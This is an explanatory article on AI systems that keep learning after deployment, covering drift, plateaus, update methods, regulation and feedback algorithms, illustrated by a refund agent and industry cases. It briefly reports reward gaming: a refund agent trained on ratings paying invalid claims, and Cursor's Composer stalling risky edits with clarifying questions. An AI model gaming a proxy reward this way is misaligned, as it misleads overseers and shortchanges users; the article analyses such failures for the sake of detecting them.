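# Learning after deployment in autonomous systems, and how to keep it aligned with intended goals

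## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Engineers usually train a machine-learning model on stored data or in a simulation, then test and release it, after which it stops learning. Some systems keep learning after release. A code editor may adjust its suggestions according to which ones programmers accept, and a ride-hailing company may let its matching program revise its estimates after each trip. Learning after deployment means any lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience since release. By this definition, a chatbot has learned if it writes a customer's name to a memory file and uses it next month, but not if it loses the name when the conversation ends. Researchers mostly treat the subject as part of continual learning.

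People test and approve the version of a system that launches, but after a few months of learning, a different version is in use. Whoever runs the system therefore has to keep evaluating it.

### One turn of the loop

An online shop might use an AI customer-service agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and picks an action: pay, refuse, ask for a photograph, or hand the case to an employee. The rule it uses to pick an action is called its policy, which is different from the shop's refund policy. Here the agent's policy is a large language model, a network trained on text to produce text. The prompts, memory, tools and code that make the model an agent are called the harness. In this example, they include the instructions it starts from, the order database it can search and the function that issues a payment.

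The agent pays, and the customer leaves a good rating. The rating is a feedback signal, meaning anything the shop observes in use and treats as evidence of good or bad behaviour. A second complaint about the same kettle would also be one. At the end of the week, the shop converts these signals into a reward, a number for each conversation. It then updates the model by adjusting its weights, the numerical settings inside the network, to make replies with a high reward more likely. An update can also change only the harness, for instance by adding a note to memory that one courier's parcels often arrive late. Before the new version replaces the one in use, it has to pass a test called an acceptance gate. On Monday it starts answering customers, and the shop uses their reactions for the next update.

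*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Airbnb. In its customer support, a language model drafts two replies and a human employee marks which is better, whether they adopted it and why, whether the help documents behind it were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Forty employees annotated more than 5,000 cases, about eleven a day each, alongside their normal work. Airbnb filters these annotations, retrains its models on them, and evaluates the models before redeploying them. An update took three months with the older pipeline, in which staff annotated production logs offline, and the new pipeline runs weekly. The models' helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, but retraining on the offline annotations had already raised it to 0.691, so the live loop's advantage is as much in speed as in quality. An important difference is that the refund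 agent deals with customers directly, without an employee in between.

### Reward, exploration and fresh data

Many such loops use reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a learner that observes a situation, produces an action and receives a number, the reward, indicating how good the action was. The learner aims to find the actions that bring the most reward. The reward often comes late. For example, a refund conversation may run to fifteen messages before the customer rates it, and the training method then has to divide the credit among all the replies.

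The choice of numbers shapes the behaviour. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model named Tab to suggest a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

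0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25 per cent. A policy that maximises this reward shows nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Had the engineers chosen 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the same model would end up much quieter. Nobody writes the threshold into the program; it follows from the reward. This is also a clear case of a proxy reward, the measured score that learning raises, as distinct from the goal it stands for. Cursor wants programmers to be more productive, and what it counts here is accepted suggestions.

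A system has to explore, trying actions whose results are uncertain, to learn which ones bring reward. Tab's training method lets the policy behave partly at random, then makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely and the others less so. Without some such variation, a system can keep learning from the same few situations. Tesauro's backgammon program learned by playing against itself, and he credited the dice with exposing it to a wide range of positions. He warned that in games without dice, a program trained this way may see only a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go.

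The data also has to be fresh. On-policy data is data that the version now in training produced itself. Tab's method, which engineers call a policy gradient method, shows why this matters. Let θ stand for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and R for the reward. The direction in which to move the weights so as to raise the average reward is

the average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s),

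where the second factor is the change in weights that makes action a more likely. The average runs over actions drawn from the current policy. Once an update has altered the weights, yesterday's samples come from a policy that no longer exists, and the estimate is no longer sound. Cursor therefore releases each new version of Tab to users and gathers the data for the next step within 1.5 to 2 hours. The refund shop, which updates weekly, has on-policy data for the first step of each week's training and steadily staler data for every step after it.

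### Frozen, retrained and continually updated systems

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) offers a precise way to compare arrangements. It defines a learning rule as a function that maps the whole history of a system's actions and observations to the policy the system will use next (strictly, to a probability distribution over policies). Arrangements differ in how that function behaves after launch.

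A frozen system keeps the same policy whatever happens. This is sometimes adequate. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers engine that has provably solved the game, so further play could not raise its win rate.

Under periodic retraining, engineers leave the policy fixed until its performance falls below a preset limit or a scheduled date arrives, then train a replacement. Performance over time follows a sawtooth pattern, declining slowly after each release and jumping at the next. Behdin and colleagues call this approach train-then-fix.

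A continually updated system has no final policy. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the update cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor serves the current version, collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from its interactions with users, converts the users' responses into rewards, computes new weights, runs test suites to catch regressions, and deploys the updated version. Each cycle takes about five hours.

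Retraining and continual updating are less distinct than they sound. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is itself a legitimate learning rule, and they distinguish the two by whether engineers or the system's own procedure triggers the change. By that test, the refund agent falls in between, because it never stops learning, but each version stays fixed for a week and people control the schedule. This is convenient for the person in charge, because someone can test, keep and restore each version separately.

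### From freezing to learning in service

For a long time, developers normally froze a system once it was trained. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, started from random weights and played against itself. After each move it adjusted the weights to bring its estimate of the outcome closer to its estimate one move later. Tesauro then tested numbered versions against strong players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie after 40. The program improved a great deal between versions, but as Behdin and colleagues note, it was frozen when it competed.

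AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, followed the same pattern. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, according to the company. By the time AlphaGo played Ke Jie in May 2017, a new version had replaced the one that beat Lee. David Silver, its lead researcher, told an audience in Wuzhen that the new version had trained on games its predecessors played against themselves and could give the version that beat Lee a three-stone head start, as Okun reported from the event. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* reports that there were millions of these training games. In effect, AlphaGo was retrained periodically without using any experience from deployment.

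Board games suit this approach because their rules stay the same and a computer can simulate as many games as anyone wants, so a policy that is good in training stays good in use. Tesauro wrote that the approach would stop working in areas such as robot control or financial trading, where it may be impossible to simulate the entire environment and a trader might have only a fixed stock of historical data. Thirty years later, the engineers behind Composer ran into a version of the same problem. They can simulate the computer on which a coding agent runs its commands quite faithfully, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. In live use, a real person directs the agent, so no simulated one is needed.

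The early results are respectable. Cursor's retrained Tab makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a rate 28 per cent higher. If these are relative changes, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer, which reduces distraction. But this improvement is in the quantity the reward was designed to increase, and it doesn't show whether the programmers write better software.

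### Change in the world, drift and plateau

A system that has stopped learning can get worse at its task when its environment changes. Behdin and colleagues demonstrated this with the Rusting Pendulum, in which a program applies force at a hinge to swing a rod upright and hold it there while friction at the hinge slowly grows. The program keeps learning throughout each run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the experimenters save a copy of its policy and run that copy without further learning. The later saved copies do as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but they fail on the rusting one because the forces they learned are too weak for the stiffer joint. The pattern held over 30 runs, but this is a toy problem with one fixed learning rate, and Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the rate might narrow the gap.

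Larger systems also become outdated. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which static language models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even with access to retrieved documents. In factories, models that predict maintenance needs have to learn each new product configuration while the old ones stay in production. Training on new data can damage performance on the old, an effect researchers call forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. In that study, methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included simple retraining on new data.

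Behdin and colleagues sort the causes of such change into four groups, and the refund agent could encounter all of them. Its own behaviour may change how customers act, for example if they learn that complaining twice gets results. Its surroundings may change, as when the shop switches couriers. Its goal may change, for example if management extends the return period. Finally, it may encounter something its training didn't cover, such as a new kind of faked photograph.

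Learning can help a deployed system respond to change, but an update can also move its behaviour in the wrong direction, even when its environment has not changed. Drift is gradual movement of behaviour away from what was intended, caused by learning. (Engineers also use the word for changes in incoming data.) A plateau is a state in which the system keeps learning but its performance stops improving before it reaches what is achievable. Anyone responsible for such a system therefore needs to find out whether it is moving towards the intended goal and whether it is still improving.

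The answers can differ. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 claims a week, of which 700 are valid under the shop's rules. The launch version pays 630 of the valid claims and wrongly pays 60 of the invalid ones, so it decides 870 claims correctly. If 90 per cent of customers who get their money leave a good rating, compared with 30 per cent of those who do not, the share of good ratings is 71.4 per cent.

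If the shop now uses ratings as the reward, then after ten weekly updates the agent pays 690 valid claims and 210 invalid ones. Its share of good ratings has risen every week, reaching 84 per cent, but it has drifted from the intended goal throughout, and its correct decisions have fallen to 780.

Suppose instead that the shop has auditors mark decisions as right or wrong and trains the agent on their marks. After ten weeks the agent still gets 870 right, while experienced staff get 950. Most of its remaining mistakes concern lost parcels, which it could resolve with a tracking number. The agent never asks for one, so training has no successful request to reinforce. Its performance has reached a plateau because it doesn't explore, not because it has drifted.

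Finally, suppose the shop freezes the launch version and then extends its return period, so that 60 claims the agent refuses each week become valid. Correct decisions drop to 810, although the agent's policy has not changed. Ratings stay the same because the same customers get paid.

| | Does the policy change? | Score, week 1 to week 10 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift (trained on ratings) | Yes | 71.4% to 84% | 87% to 78% |
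| Plateau (trained on audits) | Yes, without gain | 87% to 87% | 87% to 87%, with 95% achievable |
| Change in the world (frozen) | No | 71.4% to 71.4% | 87% to 81% |

The score alone would not have revealed the problem in any of these cases. Cursor's engineers saw a real case of drift when Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward did not penalise code it never wrote. They caught the falling rate of edits through separate monitoring. Running the launch version on the current week's claims helps to distinguish drift from change in the world. If the old version still gets 87 per cent right, learning caused the decline. If its accuracy has fallen too, the world has changed.

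To detect a plateau, the shop needs an outside standard of what is achievable, such as the 950 correct decisions of its experienced staff. It also has to separate what the agent has learned in service from what it could do on the first day. *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests for systems built on language models, includes a measure of gain for this purpose. Its tasks come from six fields, including software engineering and disease outbreak forecasting, and the tasks in each field share a hidden structure that only a system with memory can discover over time. The leading systems left clear room for improvement and often overfitted to their most recent observations.

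## Deciding whether a system should learn in service and what may change

The online shop can freeze its refund agent at launch, occasionally replace it with a newly tested version, or let it learn from each week's claims. Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system should keep learning whenever it meets two conditions, together called measurable deployment. First, the system has too little capacity, time, data or computing power to find the best policy. Second, a signal of its performance is still available after launch. The refund agent seems to qualify, since no training set covers everything customers will write and the shop can observe how they react.

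### Why the best learner might never stop

The argument rests on a 2023 definition by Abel and others, under which a learning problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. Which agents are best depends on the policies a system can represent and the rule it uses to move between them. If one of those policies is best in every situation, the system can find it and stop learning, as the checkers engine did. Behdin and colleagues think this is rare in real-world deployment. When the system can't reach such a policy, it will do worse than it could in some situations, whichever policy it settles on. The best learner therefore never settles on one policy, because the signal shows where it is doing worse and it can keep using that signal to improve.

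Much of the support for continued learning comes from the four causes of change described earlier: the system's own effects, changing surroundings, changing goals and novelty. A different cause dominates in each of Behdin and colleagues' case studies. For Cursor Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, it is novelty, because the system continually receives code unlike its training data. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, it is the system's own effects, because each match moves a driver across the city and so alters the next decision. For robots trained in simulation, it is changing surroundings, because joints wear and simulators never reproduce friction exactly. Continued learning can be worthwhile even when nothing changes. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton and others in which a learner that kept tracking recent experience outperformed one that converged on a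 fixed answer, in an environment that was stable but only partly observable.

But a conclusion about the best learner does not apply to every learner. The refund agent trained on ratings also kept learning, and its decisions got worse. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to trustworthy signals, but their examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates. These are all proxy rewards, as easy to collect as the shop's ratings, and they can fail in the same way. The second condition needs to be stricter and require that the signal rise and fall with the intended goal, even for behaviour the system has not yet tried.

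### What the Lyft and Cursor results measure

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the program that Lyft rolled out in 2021. It estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and computes the set of matches with the highest total value, counting both the fare and what each driver can expect to earn after the trip. The program then corrects its estimates with the rule

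V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the estimate for the driver's present place and time, r is the fare, V(s′) is the estimate for the destination, and d is the length of the trip. The factor γ, slightly below one, discounts later earnings, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225, and a driver there gets a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the estimate is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip turned out $20 better than expected (45 + 200 − 225). With α at 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises to $227. If α shrinks to zero over time, learning stops; if it stays above zero, the estimates keep following the market. In Miami, they climbed on New Year's Eve, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, and returned to normal some days later.

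Lyft could not test the program by giving it to half its users, because both halves would draw on the same drivers. If the program spread drivers better across a city, everyone would benefit and the difference between the groups would shrink. So Lyft ran switchback experiments, turning the program on and off for everyone in a region at once. In a simplified version, the experimenter picks the setting for one hour at random, uses the opposite setting for the next hour, and reverses the whole pattern in a second week. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so a fair test needed periods of more than four hours, and the analysts discarded data from around each switch.

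With the program on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent. Riders cancelled 3 per cent less often, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

These results are strong evidence for the program as a whole, but weaker evidence for learning in service. Lyft compared the program with its existing matching program, which did not use learned estimates of future earnings. Other ride-hailing programs had already learned such estimates from stored trips and held them fixed for perhaps a week at a time. Lyft did not test a version like that in the trial, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from estimating future earnings and how much from updating those estimates in real time.

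Cursor's evidence has a similar gap, because the 21 per cent drop in suggestions and 28 per cent rise in acceptance come from comparing the new Tab model with a previous one that had a different training objective. For the coding agent Composer, Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests, which assign users to different versions. Edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest but could add up if repeated updates keep producing them. The direct comparisons that Behdin and colleagues assemble between a system that keeps learning and one that stops come from small artificial problems such as the Rusting Pendulum. The refund shop could make this comparison itself by sending a random sample of claims to a frozen copy of the agent.

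### The case for tested snapshots

If a system stays fixed after deployment, people can test the same version that customers will use. The tool *Petri*, for example, automatically runs a language model through thousands of scenarios to uncover misbehaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, explains why such audits become harder once an agent has months of memories. Testers can write an artificial memory of the same size, but they will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. They can instead audit copies of the agent at intervals during use, which is expensive, or test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. The essay cautiously predicts that this last option will be enough if the agent learns only through text and cannot move far from the tested version.

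The order of training also matters. Developers can currently make safety training the last change before release, but a system that learns in service keeps changing after release, on data that nobody selected with safety in mind. There is evidence that further training can erode earlier safety training.

Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are no safer in the long run, because they either degrade or need people to intervene, which has its own risks. The shop's frozen agent degraded in this way, making more mistakes once management extended the return period. This is a good argument against freezing a system forever, but a much weaker one against replacing one tested snapshot with another, since that is also a way of adapting. The remaining objections to snapshots are that they arrive late and that people have to notice when one is due.

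How much harm the delay does depends on the business. A weekly snapshot would have been useless to Lyft on New Year's Eve. For the shop, waiting one week after the change in return period leads to 60 wrong decisions, while the agent that learned from ratings eventually made 90 more mistakes every week than the launch version.

A system can also learn frequently and still have its snapshots tested. Cursor tests every new version of Composer, even on a five-hour cycle. Behdin and colleagues advise companies to keep fallback policies ready in case a learner misbehaves. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat saved models as evolving rather than as separate versions, since a fallback has to be a saved and tested version.

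### Weights, memories, prompts and tools

If a system is to learn, its operator also has to decide which parts may change.

| What changes | What it can learn | Can people read the change? | How far it can move behaviour | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Skills and judgements that are hard to put into words | No, they have to infer it from behaviour | Very far, including on unrelated tasks | Restore saved weights, losing every later lesson |
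| Stored memories | Facts and past cases | Yes, if stored as text | Usually a little per note, more as notes accumulate | Delete the note and anything derived from it |
| Prompts and skills | Rules and procedures | Yes | Far, within what the model can already do | Restore the earlier text |
| Tools | New information and new actions | Programmers can read the code | Far, because tools determine which actions are possible | Remove the tool, though its past actions remain |

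Training the weights could teach the refund agent to tell a photograph of a real crack from a doctored one, a skill that even an experienced employee might be unable to explain. But training adjusts a vast number of them slightly, so if one lesson among hundreds turns out to be harmful, the shop cannot find it and remove it.

A text memory such as "this courier runs three days late in December" is easy to check and delete. Some systems store a model's internal activations instead, which are harder to read. A false text memory can still do damage. For example, a false note that the manager has approved all claims from business customers could cost the shop money every time the agent retrieves it.

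Prompts hold an agent's standing instructions, and skills are files of instructions that it loads for a particular kind of task. Editing either would suit the plateau described earlier, since one sentence telling the agent to ask for tracking numbers would avoid the problem. But a short, readable change can still be drastic. Adding "Approve every claim under €50" would overturn much of the shop's refund policy.

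Asking for a tracking number helps only if the agent has a tool to look it up. Tools can also impose limits that learning cannot remove. For example, if the payment function rejects any amount above €100, the agent cannot pay more than that in one transaction.

An operator can also confine learning to a small separate component. Jackson and colleagues recount that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a simple model with eleven inputs to score each situation and showed no suggestion when the score was below 15 per cent. This filter could only hide suggestions, so even if it were badly trained, it could not make the assistant write worse code. Cursor instead retrained the main model, which is a more flexible approach.

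### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes updates as bounded if there is a limit to how far they can take an agent from the version that testers evaluated, and as legible if people can read what the agent has learned. Both properties are matters of degree. The paper describes unbounded, illegible updates as by far the most dangerous, because nobody can easily find or remove a harmful change.

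A system that learns numbers instead of text can still be updated safely, as Lyft's program shows. Engineers can plot the learned numbers on a map and see that only downtown San Francisco offers drivers good prospects at night. Azagirre and colleagues decided against deep networks because the networks were not transparent enough for such a critical system. The program's learning is also fairly bounded. It changes only the estimated values, and a fixed procedure computes the matches from a list of permitted pairs.

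Memory stored as text can go unread if there is too much of it. If the refund agent writes one note per claim, it will have 52,000 notes after a year, and reading them at 20 seconds each would take almost 290 hours. Capping the number of notes and giving each an expiry date would make the memory easier to check and reduce its influence.

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether readable text is enough for difficult work. HunterJay, a writer cited in the essay, argues that readable forms of learning could be capable enough to automate most white-collar jobs, and the essay calls this plausible. Steven Byrnes, also quoted there, is concerned with the more ambitious learning humans have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then building further fields on them. He doubts that language models can do this, and expects that if they can, it will require changes to their weights,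 because they struggle with large bodies of connected ideas when nothing similar appeared in their training. Text memory would have to supply entire sciences through the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different work. Byrnes's claim is about centuries of accumulated invention, so a model that solves one famous problem does not refute it. Behdin and colleagues leave open the narrower question of whether a finite context window lets a system explore properly and work out which of its past actions earned a reward.

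A refund desk is at the easy end of this range, since a few pages would cover its rules, couriers and common frauds. The shop can also test whether prompting is enough by writing a lesson into the prompt and rerunning the agent on past claims it got wrong. If this fixes the mistakes without causing new ones, the shop does not need to train the weights for that lesson.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's guidance on these plans covers both updates that people make and updates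 that software makes automatically, which it also calls continuous learning.

The current edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. For a program that looks for fractures in X-rays, the first part would describe the planned change, such as retraining the program for new makes of scanner. The second would set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release the change. It might require the new version to find at least 95 per cent of fractures in images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The third would assess the change's benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the changes have to be specific, limited and verifiable. The plan also has to state how often the changes will happen, whether they are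 automatic, and whether every device gets the same update.

In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA warned that a manufacturer would probably need a new submission for a significant change outside the plan, or for a planned change that did not follow the agreed methods. Departing from the plan can lead to seizure of the devices or a court injunction. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use labels to tell users about the plan and the changes made under it.

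The statute also sets a baseline for comparison. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. This makes it harder for small changes to add up unnoticed. The refund shop has a similar reason to compare updates with its launch version, since a loss of one percentage point a week looks harmless from week to week but comes to ten points after ten weeks.

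Manufacturers had made little use of automatic learning when the FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024. Healthcare Dive reported then that the AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lender's program might reject most applicants from one district and then learn from records in which hardly anyone there has repaid a loan.

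Article 43 requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The original date was 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The transparency duties in Article 50, however, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Among other things, they require providers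 to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

In both jurisdictions, the authorities can approve a range of future changes as well as a single version. Because the developer has to specify the acceptable changes beforehand, this approach suits bounded updates with measurable pass marks better than it suits the learner that Behdin and colleagues favour, which decides for itself when and how to update.

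### A decision procedure for the refund agent

Behdin and colleagues recommend continual learning if a system receives continuing signals, it gets worse without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient.

1. **Is there anything to gain?** Yes. The frozen agent got worse after the return period changed, and even at launch it fell short of experienced staff.
2. **Does the shop have a signal it can trust?** Customer ratings fail this test, because they rose while decisions got worse. Auditors' marks pass it. If the shop could not afford audits, it should stop here and rely on snapshots that people revise and test.
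3. **How fast does it need to learn?** Couriers and return rules change over months, so a weekly update is fast enough. Each version can stay fixed for the week.
4. **What is the most readable change that would work?** The new return period needs an edit to the prompt. Lost parcels need an instruction and a tracking tool, and a late courier needs a memory note with an expiry date. Doctored photographs may require training the weights, once auditors have collected enough examples.
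5. **What must learning leave alone?** The agent may write memory notes, but only employees may change its standing instructions, its tools or the payment limit. The shop writes down these limits and the pass marks before the first update, and it keeps the launch version so that it can compare and go back.
6. **Does the law require anything more?** Handling refunds is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, but the shop has to make sure its EU customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If it later lets the agent decide who is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it needs to check again.

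Given these answers, the shop can let the agent learn weekly from audited decisions. The shop should start by changing the agent's text and tools, and train the weights only for mistakes that those changes cannot fix.

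## Turning feedback from people into updates

The refund shop has decided to let its agent learn each week from audited decisions, so it needs a way to turn what people write and do into lasting changes in the agent. Some feedback shows only that a decision went badly, while other feedback also shows what the agent should have done. This difference determines which update methods the shop can use and how much the agent can learn from one conversation.

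### Five kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What it reveals | Delay | Main source of noise | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether someone approved of the result | Seconds to days | People often rate what they received, not how well the system decided | The few customers who bother, or paid auditors |
| Behaviour, such as keeping or deleting an edit | Whether the result was useful enough to keep | Seconds to weeks | People also act for unrelated reasons | Everyone who uses the system, usually without meaning to teach it |
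| Written correction | What went wrong, and often the right action | Minutes to weeks | Vague wording, or a mistaken corrector | Users, auditors and other experts |
| Demonstration | A complete example of good work | None in use, since experts usually record it beforehand | Experts differ, and they rarely get into the system's kind of trouble | Trained staff |
| Takeover | When a person lost confidence, and how to recover | None | People step in too early or too late, with varying skill | An operator watching live |

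Ratings and behaviour are easy to collect because they come from people's normal use of the system. A second complaint about the same order takes the shop no extra effort to record, and it may come from a customer who would never fill in a rating. The other kinds of feedback usually need someone who knows the right answer, and that person's time limits how much the shop can get.

Ratings can mislead even when every customer is honest. The launch version refuses 310 claims a week, 70 of them wrongly. If, as assumed earlier, 70 per cent of refused customers leave a bad rating whether or not they deserved the money, the shop gets 217 bad ratings a week after refusals, and only 49 of them come from customers who were wrongly refused. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the same error would recur in every week's data. An auditor's mark arrives later and takes an employee's time, but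 it assesses the decision itself.

### A rating as a policy-gradient step

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The courier's record lists it as delivered, so the agent rejects the claim, and the customer leaves a thumbs-down. A few days later, an auditor looks up the tracking number and finds that the courier left the parcel at the wrong address. The agent could have found this out too, because the shop has recently given it a tracking tool.

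The shop can learn from the rating alone by taking a policy-gradient step. It first subtracts the average reward for similar conversations from the rating, so that training responds to how much better or worse than usual the result was. If a thumbs-down counts as 0 and the average is 0.7, the difference, called the advantage, is −0.7, so the step makes the refusal less likely.

In a simplified policy with four actions, each action has a score, and its probability p is proportional to the exponential of that score. A step of size η adds ηA(1 − p) to the score of the action the agent took, where A is the advantage, and subtracts ηAp from the score of each other action, using that action's own p. The table shows the result with η = 1, which is far larger than in real training. The last column shows a step of the same size that imitates the auditor's correction by reinforcing the tracking request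 with A = 1.

| Action | Before | After a step on the rating | After a step on the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| Pay | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| Hand over to an employee | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Ask for the tracking number | 1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Both steps make refusal less likely. After the rating, however, most of the lost probability goes to paying, because that was already the next most likely action. The right action hardly gains because, as in the earlier plateau example, training cannot reinforce a request that the agent hardly ever makes.

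After the first such step, the week's conversations are no longer on-policy data. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a service that handles this problem. It stores an agent's live conversations, trains on each of them repeatedly, and maximises the sum of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

Here ρ is the probability of a reply under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a reply with a positive advantage stops affecting the weights once it is 20 per cent more likely than when the agent wrote it. Fallah and colleagues tested one training method and found that results improved as they kept conversations for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable when they kept them for 50. The shop can therefore take only a limited number of useful steps on one week's data.

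### Thumbs up and thumbs down without pairs

Many methods of training on human preferences require people to compare two replies to the same message. Airbnb's employees do this, but the refund agent sends a customer only one reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists whose theory of how people perceive gains and losses inspired it.

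KTO compares the model in training with a fixed reference version, such as last week's agent. For a reply y to a message x, it computes

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

which is positive if training has made the reply more likely. It also estimates z₀, the average shift of the new model's replies away from the reference version. The value of the reply is then

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs-up, or λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs-down.

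The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λ weights set how much each kind of label counts. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value. If the model makes liked replies more likely through a crude change that affects replies in general, z₀ also rises and cancels the gain. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes the liked replies.

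Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that good examples count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as bad ones. For a week with 714 good ratings and 286 bad ones, if λ_D is 1, λ_U should be between about 1.7 and 2.5. They suggest weighting bad examples more heavily when avoiding harm matters most, which might suit a shop that loses money on every wrong payment.

In experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of replies. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, it still beat DPO after the experimenters discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. But the experimenters got most of their labels for single replies by splitting existing comparisons into separate good and bad examples, and people who compare two replies carefully may be more reliable than customers who tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down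 button.

KTO is partly protected against stray labels because σ is almost flat at its extremes. If one customer likes a rude reply and hundreds dislike similar ones, training soon makes such replies so unlikely that the one positive label has almost no effect. A rare but correct label can lose its influence in the same way. KTO also cannot fix an error that most of the labels share, such as the bad ratings after correct refusals.

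### Corrections in the agent's own conversations

When auditors write down the right action, the agent can learn by imitation. In the simplest version, the shop would collect transcripts from experienced staff and train the agent to reproduce their replies. This works as long as the agent's conversations resemble theirs. But experienced staff seldom mix up two orders, so their transcripts contain few examples of how to recover. Once the agent makes that mistake, it is likely to make another, because its training barely covered the situation.

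*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how badly these errors can compound. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations that experts encounter, and a conversation has T steps. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a 15-step conversation and an error rate of 2 per cent, that is up to 4.5 mistakes, compared with 0.3 without compounding.

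Their solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on conversations that staff handled.
2. Let this policy handle conversations, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask staff what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add their answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the full set, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineers keep the version that does best on validation data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job in step 3 as deciding whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

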